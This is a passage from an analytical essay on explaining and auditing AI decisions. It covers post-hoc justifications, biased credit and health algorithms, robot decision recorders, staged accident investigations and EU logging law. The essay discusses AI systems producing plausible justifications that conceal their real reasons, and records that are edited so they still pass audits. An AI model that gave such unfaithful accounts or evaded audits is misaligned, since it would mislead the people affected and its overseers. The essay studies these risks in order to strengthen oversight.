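If Dave learned only that his ethnicity had influenced the advice, he might reject it and choose the wrong treatment. A justification that mentioned food would show Susan what she had overlooked. The example supports the third premise well, because Dave can check the reason himself. But the software has no information about Dave that Susan lacks. She typed his background into the notes, and the software can at best infer from it that he probably cares about food. A patient from the same background who doesn't care about food could get the same recommendation and reason, which would be wrong for him, so someone still has to ask each patient whether food matters to him.

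For the second premise, Muralidharan and Savulescu use an algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. It allocated health care by predicting how much each patient would cost, as a proxy for medical need. Among patients with the same predicted cost, Black patients were sicker than white ones. If need is the right criterion, the algorithm treated Black patients wrongly. But cost might be a fair proxy if the right criterion is how much a patient would benefit from care. We can't tell from the formula which criterion is right.

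The premise is true, but it doesn't show that the formula is useless. People have to find out that the algorithm predicts costs before they can ask whether cost is a fair proxy for need.

### Good arguments for bad verdicts

A system that always produces an argument will also produce one when the recommendation is wrong. Muralidharan and Savulescu accept this risk and make three replies. First, bad justifications don't weaken a sound one. Second, the black box should also be reliable, so that bad arguments are rare. Third, people are better at finding errors in someone else's argument than at producing a sound one, which is why we have peer review. They add that an argument for a wrong decision must contain a mistake of fact or reasoning that an expert could find.

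Their own example shows how hard it can be to find a mistake in an argument. Susan goes over her case for chemotherapy again and sees nothing wrong with it. Each step is reasonable, but she left out food. If the software had recommended chemotherapy and produced the same argument, she would probably have missed the omission there too.

They also compare two algorithms. A is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons. B is right 80% of the time and comes with a second system that generates arguments for B's answers. They would follow B when the two algorithms disagree and the argument for B's answer shows that A has made a mistake. This is sensible if the user can recognise such an argument, and a short calculation shows how reliably the user must do so.

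Suppose that the question has two possible answers, the algorithms make their errors independently, and B's argument is sound exactly when its answer is right. A is right and B wrong in 0.99 × 0.20 = 19.8% of cases, while B is right and A wrong in 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.8%. When they disagree, A is therefore about 25 times as likely to be right, before anyone reads the argument. If the user accepts every sound argument and rejects 90% of the unsound ones, 71% of the arguments accepted in these disagreements (1.98 out of every 2.78) still support a wrong answer. The user would have to reject about 96% of the unsound arguments before it made sense to follow B.

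*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) reviews experiments that give little reason to expect such vigilance. In one, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of software. Recruiters with software that was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse than those with software that was 75% accurate. The second reply can undermine the third, because reliable software may lead people to check it less.

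Explanations sometimes help. In an experiment with reasoning puzzles, people who received only a chatbot's answers kept relying on it after it became less accurate, and explanations seemed to reduce this overreliance. Counterfactuals and lists of important features have usually done little to improve people's performance, but explanations designed to make checking easy have done better. None of these tasks involved a second system's moral arguments, so the evidence is indirect.

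The reply that users can check the reasons is strong when a reason rests on a fact they know or can look up. It is weak when the argument omits something users have also overlooked or depends on how much weight a consideration deserves.

### Two credit-score cut-offs

Biased software can also produce reasons that are acceptable when considered individually. In another of Muralidharan and Savulescu's cases, Sam, a Black man with a credit score of 680, applies for a loan. The black box rejects Black applicants with scores below 720, but typically rejects similar white applicants only when their scores are around 660. The second system's reason for rejecting Sam is that his score is below 720 and his income is in a certain bracket. Either cut-off would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so a banker who doesn't remember the other files will see nothing wrong.

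Muralidharan and Savulescu agree that this is unfair, but they propose auditing the reasons. An auditor who finds 720 in some files and 660 in others has found the bias without opening the black box. They think transparent algorithms need such audits too, because the use of race doesn't by itself show that a procedure is unfair. Where past injustice has affected people's finances, even a model that estimates repayment without bias against any group may use race or something correlated with it.

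The audit works if the reasons include their cut-offs. But the second system could cite Sam's short employment history and a white applicant's rising income, and no two files would contradict each other. As in fairwashing, every statement could be true. The auditor could insist on rules that cover all applicants and entail the bank's decisions. The bank would then be keeping something close to an argument-based record.

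Babic and colleagues, who include Savulescu, describe a related problem. A hospital treats the sickest flu patients first, notices that most of them are white, and switches to treating the poorest. The final mix of patients may be balanced, and each patient can receive a true justification, but no single justification reveals the switch. They think the hospital should at least disclose the switch. They also think that people generally should not automate justifications, because descriptive facts can't determine which ethical principle to adopt. That view is hard to reconcile with a second system that writes moral arguments by itself.

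Another reply is that the banker's reasons matter, not the algorithm's. Suppose a bank requires a score of 700 and rejects Shyam, an Indian man with 680. The software applies a cut-off of 710 to Indian applicants, but no Indian applicant has scored between 700 and 710. Muralidharan and Savulescu consider the bank's decisions fair because the banker applied the same standard to everyone. If the software had recommended rejecting an Indian applicant with 705, the banker could have seen that the stated reason didn't apply and granted the loan.

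This is right if the banker bases the decision on the stated reasons. An experimenter could test this by attaching irrelevant reasons to the same recommendations. A banker who still followed the recommendations would be relying on the algorithm, so its hidden cut-off would matter.

### Reasons for someone to take responsibility

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2022) also want software to give reasons to the person who decides, but these must be the reasons that drove the recommendation. Two of the paper's four authors had previously worked on the hospital robot.

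In their example, Herbert, a personnel manager, rejects a Black woman called April because hiring software advised against her. The software is biased against Black women, but it is accredited and Herbert has good reason to trust it. Baum and colleagues hold that people are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. Herbert knows he is rejecting April but is not in a position to know he is discriminating against her, so he isn't morally responsible for the discrimination. If the developers couldn't have foreseen it either, April has nobody to blame.

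If Herbert learns that the software relied on April's college, her hobbies and her postcode, he may recognise the college as historically Black, become suspicious and compare April with similar candidates. A justification that cited her lack of management experience could be true and still leave him worse off, because it would give him no reason to look further.

In a second version, Herbert had put April among his top three candidates, but the software leaves her out. The software may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without knowing its reasons, Herbert can't tell which, and his choice will be arbitrary. A second system of the kind Muralidharan and Savulescu propose could point out the pattern. If the pattern is real, it is a reason against hiring April even if the software didn't use it, but it helps to clear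 the software of bias only if the software ranked her on that basis.

Baum and colleagues also want to know what role each consideration played. Suppose Yale admitted April after her mother paid a bribe. The software might treat the bribe as cancelling the value of her degree, as evidence of poor character, or as both. Herbert might agree with one of these roles and not the other, but a counterfactual such as "Without the bribe, the software would have recommended her" doesn't distinguish between them. Argumentation frameworks, which Baum and colleagues suggest as one possible format, can represent the difference through attacks between arguments.

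A recommendation's value as evidence also depends on the considerations behind it. If an image classifier labels an animal a wolf because of snow in the picture, the animal may well be a wolf, but the label is a poor reason to think so. This is a better objection to the second premise than the proxy for medical need. A user who can't judge directly whether a decision is correct has to judge how far to trust the recommendation.

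However, the actual reasons may be hard to obtain. Baum and colleagues concede that a neural network may contain nothing that people would recognise as a reason. In that case, they would imitate the network with a simpler system, as LIME does, and attribute reasons to the simpler system. Herbert might then read an explanation based on April's work experience when the original network had used her postcode.

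### Approximate explanations in medicine

Doctors might accept a somewhat inaccurate explanation if it still helped them treat people. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring 2025, published in the Hastings Center Report in 2026) argues that such explanations can help. In one study it cites, radiologists used software to look for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Radiologists and software together were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the software also highlighted the areas that had most influenced its output. Specialists who saw these highlights were more likely to follow the software when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

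This is good evidence that an explanation can be incomplete and still useful. It gives less support for using a second system that doesn't have to report the first one's reasons, because the highlights are supposed to show, at least roughly, what affected the output. Software that highlighted any suspicious area, whether or not the black box had used it, might also help radiologists, but testing that would take another experiment.

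Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that in some studies, explanations made people more inclined to accept the software's output without checking, or made teams of people and software perform worse than they did without explanations. In another study, explanations with no information produced about as much self-reported trust as real ones. If bankers and doctors react the same way, we can't assume that they base their decisions on the reasons they receive. Hatherley and colleagues suggest making users wait 30 seconds, or record their own judgment, before they see the recommendation. Recording a judgment first would also show how often the software changed it.

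They also mention a manager who rejects a proposal to improve an organisation's computer systems, citing a real lack of money, but is actually worried about their own role. As with the delivery robot's stop, the justification is good but doesn't predict the next decision.

### People rationalise too

The manager's case suggests a defense of after-the-fact justifications from machines. People often don't know why they made a decision, and they invent reasons that sound sensible. If we accept such reasons from a doctor or a judge, it seems unfair to demand more from software. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this the equal opacity argument.

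The best-known evidence that people can sincerely justify choices they didn't make comes from experiments on *choice blindness*. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for preferring a face they had rejected.

Peters thinks the argument overlooks how giving a reason affects later choices. When participants in follow-up studies chose between the same faces again, they tended to choose the one they had defended. In a similar experiment on political opinions, people came to hold the view the experimenter had falsely attributed to them. The change was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it. People treat a stated reason as a commitment, partly because others criticise them if they ignore it. A reason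 that was false when given can therefore become a cause of later decisions.

Ordinary explanation software has no such effect. Peters imagines a black box that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while its explanation cites age. The explanation will stay false unless a programmer notices, because nothing makes the black box start using age. A human official who cited age would feel at least some pressure to use it.

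The difference is real, but nobody has measured its size. Peters knows of no study that compares how well people's reasons and software's explanations predict later decisions. Peters also infers that people usually live up to their stated reasons from the fact that others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. This evidence is weak, because Sam's banker could be inconsistent for years without anyone comparing the files.

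Designers could also make a machine's reasons binding, as ArgEval does by scoring every patient with the same arguments. Peters expects this to reduce accuracy if the black box is accurate because it is complex. Language models are a partial exception, because a justification stays in the conversation and can influence later answers there, though not in a new conversation. The justification may also use a different kind of argument from the reasoning text, so even a model that followed it consistently could be following a new reason instead of the original one.

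### A correct refusal with the wrong cause

The health-spending case, here with invented numbers, shows which tasks need the actual reasons. A hospital runs a programme for patients with three or more serious chronic conditions. Its software predicts each patient's yearly cost from past bills and accepts anyone at $9,000 or above, without counting conditions. The hospital has spent about $3,000 a year per condition on white patients but $2,000 on Black patients, who received less care for the same illnesses.

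| Serious conditions | Meets the criterion | White patient | Black patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | $6,000, refused | $4,000, refused |
| 3 | yes | $9,000, accepted | $6,000, refused |
| 4 | yes | $12,000, accepted | $8,000, refused |
| 5 | yes | $15,000, accepted | $10,000, accepted |

The software refuses a Black woman who applies with two conditions. The second system's justification is that she has two conditions and the programme requires three. This is true and shows that the refusal is correct. If her doctor only wants to know whether to overrule the software today, that justification is enough. A justification is also enough for Dave's choice of treatment once he has confirmed that he cares about food. Babic and colleagues point out that people take paracetamol without a complete account of how it works, because they trust the institutions that test and approve drugs.

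The justification fails when she uses it to predict the next decision. It leads her to expect a place if she develops a third condition, but the software will refuse her with three conditions and with four. To predict these refusals, she needs the $9,000 rule or another account that implies the same decisions, such as the table.

If the patient had three conditions, the second system would have to defend a wrong refusal. A doctor who knows the criterion could count her conditions and overrule the refusal, as Muralidharan and Savulescu would expect. The patient could also win an appeal on this ground without knowing anything about costs. But if the programme were for "patients who need extra support", the second system could write that her conditions were stable, and neither she nor the doctor could easily show that the refusal was wrong.

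An investigator could discover discrimination by comparing Black and white patients who have three or four conditions. This would reveal the gap without access to the software's reasons, but finding the cause would take more work. Changing only a patient's recorded race would not change the software's output, so the software might seem not to discriminate. Changing the patient's past bills would show where the gap came from.

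An engineer needs the same finding to repair the software. Knowing that it predicts costs, she can train it to predict need instead, but if she has read only the justifications, she will think that it already counts conditions. Buijsman mentions a Tesla whose software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed down on the highway. A second system might have justified this as sensible caution at night, and the engineers would not have learned from that justification that the moon was the cause. They could guess the cause of that error from the moon's colour and shape. For subtler errors, they may have to examine the network's internal workings, and even then a targeted change can have unintended effects.

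Blame depends on why people acted as well as on why the software produced its output. A manager who chose to predict costs while knowing that Black patients received less care is more to blame than one who couldn't have known. A doctor who approves a wrongful refusal after reading that the patient's conditions are stable may be in Herbert's position. To assign blame, an investigator has to find out what the software responded to, who chose that and what each person could have known, and a sound argument for the outcome doesn't provide any of this information.

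Buijsman proposes to avoid part of the problem by changing what the software does. The final decision has to be explainable, and people can explain it from their own reasons if they do more than approve or reject an output. In Dave's case, the software could prompt Susan to ask how he would feel about losing his appetite. Susan would learn what she had missed, and the software would make no recommendation that needed justifying.

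## What does an auditor need from a record, and do records help?

Suppose an auditor has to check the eldercare robot's warning a year later. The manufacturer has since updated the software twice, the patient barely remembers the morning, and his daughter mainly remembers that nobody called her, so the auditor has to rely on what the robot stored. To rerun the decision, she needs everything that could have changed it, not just the arguments.

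### A sample entry

The scores, clauses and arguments in the entry below come from the model by Liao and colleagues. The times, versions and sources are invented. The entry includes the three arguments missing from the preprint, numbered X11 (warning over charging), X12 (notifying over charging) and X13 (warning over notifying).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | reminder due (pharmacy schedule); reminder given (robot's speech log); medicine refused (speech recogniser, sound clip 311); battery full (battery gauge); the other six perceptions false |
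| Options considered | charge, remind, engage, warn, notify, seek a task; none ruled out |
| Scores | all six rows, including warn (0, 0, 1, −1, 0, −1, 0) and notify (0, 0, 1, −1, 0, −2, 0) |
| Norms and priorities | clauses u1 to u10, with all their minimums |
| Software versions | speech recogniser 5.0, decision tree 2.1, clauses 4.0, argument builder 1.3 |
| Arguments | all thirteen, including X2 (warning is acceptable, so warn) and X13 (u3; warning is acceptable, so notifying is not) |
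| Attacks | all of them, including those of X13 on X3, X6, X10 and X12 |
| Rule that settled the conflicts | grounded extension; no tie to break |
| Conclusion | warn, 09:04:10 |
| Action taken | warning spoken, 09:04:12 (speaker log, sound clip 312) |

Each input needs a source because "medicine refused" could come from a speech recogniser, a sensor in the pill dispenser or a nurse, and an auditor would check each differently. The list of options matters because an option the robot never considered can't defeat the one it chose. If the network had been down and the robot had dropped notifying from its list, it would still have given a warning, but the answer to the daughter's question would be different.

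A record should include the version number of the clauses the robot used, which is easy to forget. Suppose the manufacturer has since raised u7's minimum on autonomy from −4 to 0. If an auditor reran the decision with the new clauses, warning would no longer beat seeking a task, and the grounded extension would contain the arguments for both. She might wrongly conclude that the robot had ignored its own principle.

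### Replaying, deriving and changing a premise

The quickest check is to replay the decision. The auditor loads the stored inputs into the same version of the software and sees whether it chooses to warn again. If it doesn't, an input is missing, someone has changed the record, or the software made a random choice that the record doesn't cover. The hospital robot breaks ties at random, so a replay could come out differently unless the record includes the seed for its random number generator. A replay can't find a bug, because the same software will repeat the mistake.

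To find bugs, the auditor can derive the decision independently from the inputs, the clauses and the rule of acceptance, by hand or with her own program. If the manufacturer's program left out three of the thirteen arguments, every replay would leave out the same three, but the auditor's own derivation would include them.

An independent derivation also exposes rules that are too vague to follow. For example, the automated library's procedure can be read in two ways, each giving a different score to keeping quiet. An auditor who got one score and found the other in the record would know that the difference needed explaining.

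A decision can pass both checks even if the arguments had no effect on what the robot did. Suppose the manufacturer has added a setting that stops the robot from calling anyone at night. One night a patient refuses his medicine, and the robot warns him. The usual arguments are in the record, and they imply a warning, so the replay and the derivation both produce one.

Changing one premise can reveal the setting. In the eldercare calculation, lowering the harm score for warning from 1 to 0 made the arguments favour notifying the overseer. If the auditor makes the same change in the robot's software and the robot still gives a warning, something other than the recorded arguments is determining its choice. She has to leave the clock set to night, though, because at noon the robot would take the action the arguments favour. She also needs the robot's software or an exact copy, because with only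 the record she can work out what the arguments imply but not whether the robot would act on them.

Changing one input at a time may not show which inputs matter, since two inputs can each be sufficient for the same decision. The eldercare robot's ten yes-or-no perceptions allow 10 single changes, 45 changes of two at once and 1,024 combinations in all, few enough for a program to try every one. Including the hour of the day would raise the total to 24,576, which is still manageable. No program could try every input to a language model, which accepts any text.

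### Faults that pass all three checks

Some faults leave the record consistent with itself, so the auditor has to look outside it:

| Fault | Example | Where the auditor could look |
|---|---|---|
| An argument that nobody entered | the medicine makes the patient sick | the patient, his nurse, earlier complaints |
| A false sensor reading | the recogniser heard "not yet" as a refusal | the sound clip, the pill dispenser |
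| A bad norm | u7 lets a small reduction in harm outweigh any intrusion | the cases behind the clause, ethicists, the people affected |
| A record altered later | someone changed an input and the conclusion together | a copy held by someone else |
| An action that departs from the conclusion | the robot chose to warn, but its speaker was broken | the microphone recording, witnesses |

As with the bridge robot, the auditor can't detect a false input or a bad norm from a rerun. But she can change a premise and learn that the decision depended on the refusal, which makes the sound clip worth listening to.

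An edited record can pass an audit if the editor is careful to keep its parts consistent. Suppose the patient had already ignored a warning, and the robot's rules required it to call the overseer, but it only warned him again. Someone who changes "ignored warning" from true to false may produce a record in which the second warning follows correctly from the rules.

Winfield and colleagues' draft standard for robot recorders gives every record a non-cryptographic checksum, a short code computed from the record's contents. The checksum can reveal accidental damage, such as corruption from a failing memory card, but it gives little protection against fraud, because anyone who edits a record can compute a new checksum to match.

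A stronger design would compute a cryptographic code from each entry together with the code of the entry before it, and regularly send the latest code to someone outside the company. Anyone who changed an entry would then have to recompute every later code, and the last one still wouldn't match the outside copy. But this protects an entry only after the robot has written it, so if the robot records a false conclusion, the system will preserve it.

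An auditor needs evidence from outside the decision software to discover that a robot's action departed from the software's conclusion. The draft standard has one field for the motor position the controller commanded and another for the position the motor reached. A difference between them would show that the robot didn't do what it had decided to do, but both fields are optional.

### The ethical black box

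The draft standard grew out of *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017), which proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. "Black box" here means a recorder, not a model that nobody can read. Large aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement. Winfield and colleagues call the robot's recorder "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to deploy social robots, which interact directly with people, without one. The word doesn't describe the recorder's contents.

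Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't disturb the robot. The draft suggests that a robot could also use its recorder to explain, when asked, why it just did something. But according to a footnote in the draft, this would break the one-way rule, since the robot's controller would have to read what the recorder had stored.

An auditor couldn't rerun the decision logged in the draft's sample record, in which a small wheeled robot turns left. The record contains the robot's battery level, two wheel angles, eight infrared readings, the decision code 0020 and the reason "obstacle detected". Two of the infrared readings are 0.23 and 0.15 and the other six are 0.05, so the sensors probably did pick something up. But even with the optional reason field filled in, the record doesn't include the reading at which the robot counts something as an obstacle, or why it turned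 instead of stopping.

Another example in the draft presumably contains a typing error. A user tells a robot to halt and later to run. Both commands have the timestamp 08:40:27.1, but the second appears between entries from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. In a real log, an investigator would have to decide whether to trust the timestamp or the order of the entries.

For moral decisions, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes that the recorder should also store the internal states of the robot's *ethical governor*, the component responsible for its ethical reasoning. An investigator could then find out why the robot made a wrong decision. This works best if the governor applies explicit rules, because its states would then resemble an argument-based record. If the governor were a neural network, its states would be long lists of numbers. The paper leaves open what to record, how often and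 over what period, and how to protect people's privacy.

### Staged accidents

RoboTIPS, a project by researchers in Bristol and Oxford, tested the black box by staging accidents with volunteers. In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues explain that the recorder becomes a safety mechanism only as part of an investigation in which people also question witnesses and experts.

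In the first scenario in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020), a neighbour finds an 85-year-old woman collapsed on the floor while a care robot wanders about. The robot should have called for help but apparently didn't. The researchers planned to hire an actor to play the woman, recruit a neighbour and a paramedic who didn't know what would happen, and choose investigators from outside the project.

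The pandemic delayed the pilot until April 2022. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) reports that five colleagues from the Bristol laboratory played the injured man, the neighbour, the paramedic, a cleaner and the house manager. Only the colleague playing the injured man knew the whole plot. Two investigators from Oxford inspected the scene and the robot, interviewed everyone and read the log. They correctly worked out the part the robot had played.

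The project staged the full event in July 2022, with five volunteers, a specialist in accident investigation and a specialist in robot safety. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that these investigators also reached the correct answer. Winfield withheld the pilot's detailed findings to avoid spoiling the next run, so the account doesn't show how much the investigators learned from the log and how much from witnesses, who were not always reliable.

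The second scenario, in June 2023, concerned a young girl who had become too attached to a robotic dog. A software virus had changed the dog's behaviour, which distressed her. For ethical and practical reasons, the team staged only the investigation. The investigators used testimony and the log to find out why the dog's behaviour had changed.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives a much fuller account of the third event, from February 2024. Paul, a warehouse worker, wears a powered exoskeleton that helps him lift boxes. He gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul pushed him, which Paul denies. Paul then goes back to work alone, against his manager's advice, and a box falls on his face. He says the exoskeleton stopped responding. The manager thinks Paul was upset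 and made a wrong movement.

In reality, the team had cut the exoskeleton's power. The recorder was supposed to store twelve values once a second. Six came from muscle sensors and the motor decisions based on them, and the other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. A fault on the day meant that it stored no muscle readings. Two investigators who didn't know the scenario reached these conclusions:

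| Question | What the log contained | What the people involved said | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | no arm movement at the time, muscle readings missing | they contradicted each other | low |
| Why did the box fall? | every value dropped to zero | Paul said that the device had stopped responding | high |

The log was valuable for the second question because it supported Paul's account over the manager's. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss. But they also recommend that the recorder store a "heartbeat", a regular signal that the robot is on and working, because a record full of zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed. The investigators in the scenario still had good grounds for confidence because the exoskeleton was so stiff that the paramedic couldn't move Paul's arm.

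The scuffle was harder to resolve. The lack of recorded arm movement suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike, but without the muscle readings the investigators couldn't be confident. Even working muscle sensors might not have settled the question, because a quick shove can happen between readings taken a second apart.

The investigators had trouble reading the log and wanted a tool that could plot the values or replay them as an animation. They also wished they had an exoskeleton expert. They thought they should have looked at the log before the interviews to ask better questions. But they warned that logs can be persuasive and misleading because they record only part of what happened. Their recommendations included a fail-safe to stop the exoskeleton from freezing under a load and an alarm for failed muscle sensors.

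Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues report in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour* that investigators interviewed for the project expected witnesses to describe a social robot as they would a person, for example as shy. An investigator then has to find out what the robot physically did. The robot might also give its own account of an accident, but Salvini and colleagues advise investigators not to take such a post hoc explanation at face value.

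### How much did the logs help?

The investigators did well, but how much the logs helped is unknown, because no comparison team investigated the same accident without a log. Carl Macrae, the lead investigator of the exoskeleton accident, also co-wrote the 2020 plan, which had ruled out project researchers as investigators. This matters less because neither investigator knew the scenario.

The exoskeleton's log contained measurements and motor decisions but no arguments, so the event didn't test an argument-based record. Such a record wouldn't have explained the power cut. It would be more useful in a case like the refused medicine, where the machine works as intended but people disagree about its choice.

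A controlled test could give one such case to many teams, randomly assigned to receive testimony alone, testimony with an event log, or testimony with both an event log and an argument-based record. Researchers would plant known faults, such as a misheard refusal, a missing objection and an altered entry, and count the faults each team found and the false alarms it raised. Some records should contain a plausible argument for a wrong decision, because a tidy record could make auditors careless, as more accurate software seemed to make the recruiters in Buijsman's review.

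The test would have to be fairly large. If half the teams found a given fault without the argument-based record and three-quarters found it with the record, researchers would need about 58 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Staging a live accident for each team would be impractical, but all the teams could work from one recorded incident.

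### No lasting change without a record

An auditor can't run any check if the system kept no record, or kept one only when it was convenient. *TRACE*, a July 2026 proposal by Edward Chang and Emily Chang, addresses this problem for software agents by requiring a record before any lasting change. The agent can't store a memory, approve a plan or update an obligation until a record with a verdict exists.

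The record states the agent's claim, the kind of claim it is, the evidence, the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim, the tests, any failures, what is still missing and the verdict. The kind of claim sets the standard of evidence. For example, evidence of a correlation between refusing medicine and being confused is not enough to establish that a particular patient refused because he was confused, since that is a claim about a cause.

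Chang and Chang compare the design with a database's write-ahead log, which stores each change before the database makes it. The log makes recovery possible after a crash but doesn't improve the database's decisions. Similarly, a TRACE record doesn't make the underlying model more accurate. Other parts of the system use the record's verdict to decide whether a plan goes ahead.

In the paper's main example, an agent is planning a rescue during a flood. A predictive model assigns high confidence to one plan, but other scores indicate that the prediction has little support and that the situation is unlike those the model covers. The agent therefore postpones the decision and requests an observation from a drone. It adds the new information to the record without erasing the old claim, then approves a different route. Chang and Chang present this as an illustration, not an experimental result.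 They specify an evaluation of the whole system but leave it to future work.

Under the rule, a negative verdict stops the plan, so the record has some control over what happens, which an explanation written beside an answer may not have. But the record may still be wrong about why the model proposed the plan, and a language model could fill in the evidence fields with plausible text. The designer also has to define what counts as a lasting change. If a spoken warning doesn't count, and the eldercare robot needs no approved plan to give one, it could warn a patient without recording anything.

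### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires *high-risk* systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. These systems include many used in employment, education and access to essential services. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and monitor the system after it goes on the market. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that provide the systems and the organisations that use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

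These articles require logs to record events, but not the reasons for decisions. Article 12 is most specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Their logs must include the period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Even this list doesn't include why the system declared a match. The Act separately requires technical documentation of a system's general logic and main design choices. This documentation could help an auditor derive a decision, but it describes the system as a whole. A log for the refused medicine might therefore comply if it contained only the refusal and the warning, with their times.

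The logging duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

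Many robots will come under the EU's machinery regulation instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* amends the AI Act to take machinery out of its full high-risk regime. The European Commission must write the high-risk requirements, including those on logs, into the machinery regulation. If the eldercare robot counts as machinery, its manufacturer will have to follow those rules.

Technical standards could make the duties more precise, but they are late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. European Parliament Research lists the rest as still in development, so manufacturers have no harmonised standard for what a log should contain.

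The public may want stricter rules for some machines. Salvini and colleagues cite a survey about an unoccupied self-driving car that hits a girl with no witnesses. In it, 73% of respondents expected the law to prohibit driving by software that can't recall such a collision, 12% didn't and 15% were unsure. Most also wanted the car to store data for reconstructing the accident, such as when it recognised the person as human and whether it tried to avoid the collision. These data are mostly about events too, but knowing when the car recognised her would help to explain what it did next.

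### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

Arguments take up little space. A full version of the sample entry might fill a few kilobytes as plain text. At 3 kilobytes per entry, a robot that stored one every second would produce about 260 megabytes a day. It would produce far less if it stored an entry only when its decision changed.

The evidence behind the inputs takes up much more space. In an example from the draft standard, a robot stores a camera frame of 307,200 bytes every 10 seconds, or about 2.7 gigabytes a day and 480 gigabytes in six months. Since the recorder overwrites its oldest entries, a robot with 32 gigabytes for camera frames would lose each frame after 12 days. If sound clips disappeared as quickly, a daughter who complained after a month could find out how the robot had reasoned from her father's refusal, but not whether he had actually refused. The designer could protect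 some clips from overwriting but would have to predict which ones someone will need.

The evidence that helps an auditor most can also be the most intrusive. A camera in a patient's bedroom records him dressing as well as refusing his medicine, and an entry such as "confused this morning" is medical information. The robot could delete the clip and keep only a cryptographic hash of it. An auditor could use the hash to verify that a surviving copy hadn't been altered, but without a copy she couldn't check what the patient said.

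Companies may also refuse to hand over the data. Salvini and colleagues recall that Apple wouldn't unlock the phone of one of the killers in the 2015 San Bernardino attack, and that in 2017 Amazon refused to give the police data from a murder suspect's Echo speaker. In such cases, the owner's privacy conflicts with the needs of the investigation. With a care robot, the patient might want investigators to have the data while the manufacturer does not.

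Trade secrets are a particular problem for argument-based records because an auditor can't derive a decision from the name of a rule. She needs u7's actual minimums, which took the developers time and money to produce and a competitor could copy. Some companies already withhold comparable information about language models, such as the encrypted reasoning of GPT-5.4. Investigators may also need the manufacturer's help to interpret a log, and Salvini and colleagues note that this is awkward when the manufacturer is a party to the dispute.

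A manufacturer could show the clauses to an auditor who agreed to keep them confidential. The auditor could then carry out all three checks and report that the warning followed from the robot's principle. The patient's daughter would have to trust the auditor's report, because she couldn't rerun the decision herself.

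## Do recorded arguments help the people a decision affects?

An auditor's report that the robot followed its principle may not satisfy the patient's daughter. She may want to understand why the robot warned her father instead of calling her, find reasons to accept that choice, challenge it, or change the rule so that the robot calls her next time.

To understand the decision, the daughter needs only a short, faithful explanation: the warning reduced the risk as much as a call would have, and it intruded less. She could follow this and still be furious. To accept the decision, she needs a justification that appeals to something she cares about, such as her father's independence. To challenge it, she needs a premise she can dispute. The obvious one is that a warning protects him as well as a call does, but the robot's record shows this only as two equal numbers in the harm column, so she might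 never notice it. To change the rule, she has to find out who chose it and how it affects all the patients, which she can't learn from the record of a single morning.

An account that serves one of these purposes can hinder another. For example, a kind and sensible justification might persuade the daughter to accept the warning and keep her from discovering that the speech recogniser had misheard her father.

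### Triggering a review and overturning a decision

*Contestability* is a person's ability to challenge a decision on stated grounds and get it reviewed or changed. Huang and Grote distinguish it from *recourse*, the ability to get a better result next time. A job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview can do one before she applies again, but that gives her no reason to think the employer made a mistake. Recourse also assumes that both sides want to cooperate. In a challenge, their interests conflict, and the institution may prefer that nobody finds the error.

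Huang and Grote describe two standards for the information a person needs to challenge a decision. The *triggering standard* requires information that shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. The *overturn standard* requires enough information to reverse the decision. They base their definition of contestability on the triggering standard. This seems right, because an ordinary person can rarely prove an error before a review begins.

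The invented home-nursing programme illustrates both standards. The 84-year-old applicant scored 32 and needed 50. The hospital could send her a counterfactual: "If you had missed no appointments, you would have got a place." Suppose it also stores an argument for deducting 24 points from people who live alone and have missed an appointment. The argument is that they are often out when the nurse calls, and wasted visits take time from other patients.

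| Her complaint | With the counterfactual | With the recorded argument |
|---|---|---|
| She kept the appointment and has a letter from the clinic to prove it | Triggers a review and overturns the refusal, since her score becomes 56 | The same |
| She missed it because nobody could drive her | Triggers nothing, since she did miss it | Triggers a review, since someone who can't get out will be at home for the nurse. Overturns the refusal if the hospital allows exceptions |
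| The hospital has no evidence that such people are often out | She doesn't know that the hospital believes this | Triggers a review of the penalty |

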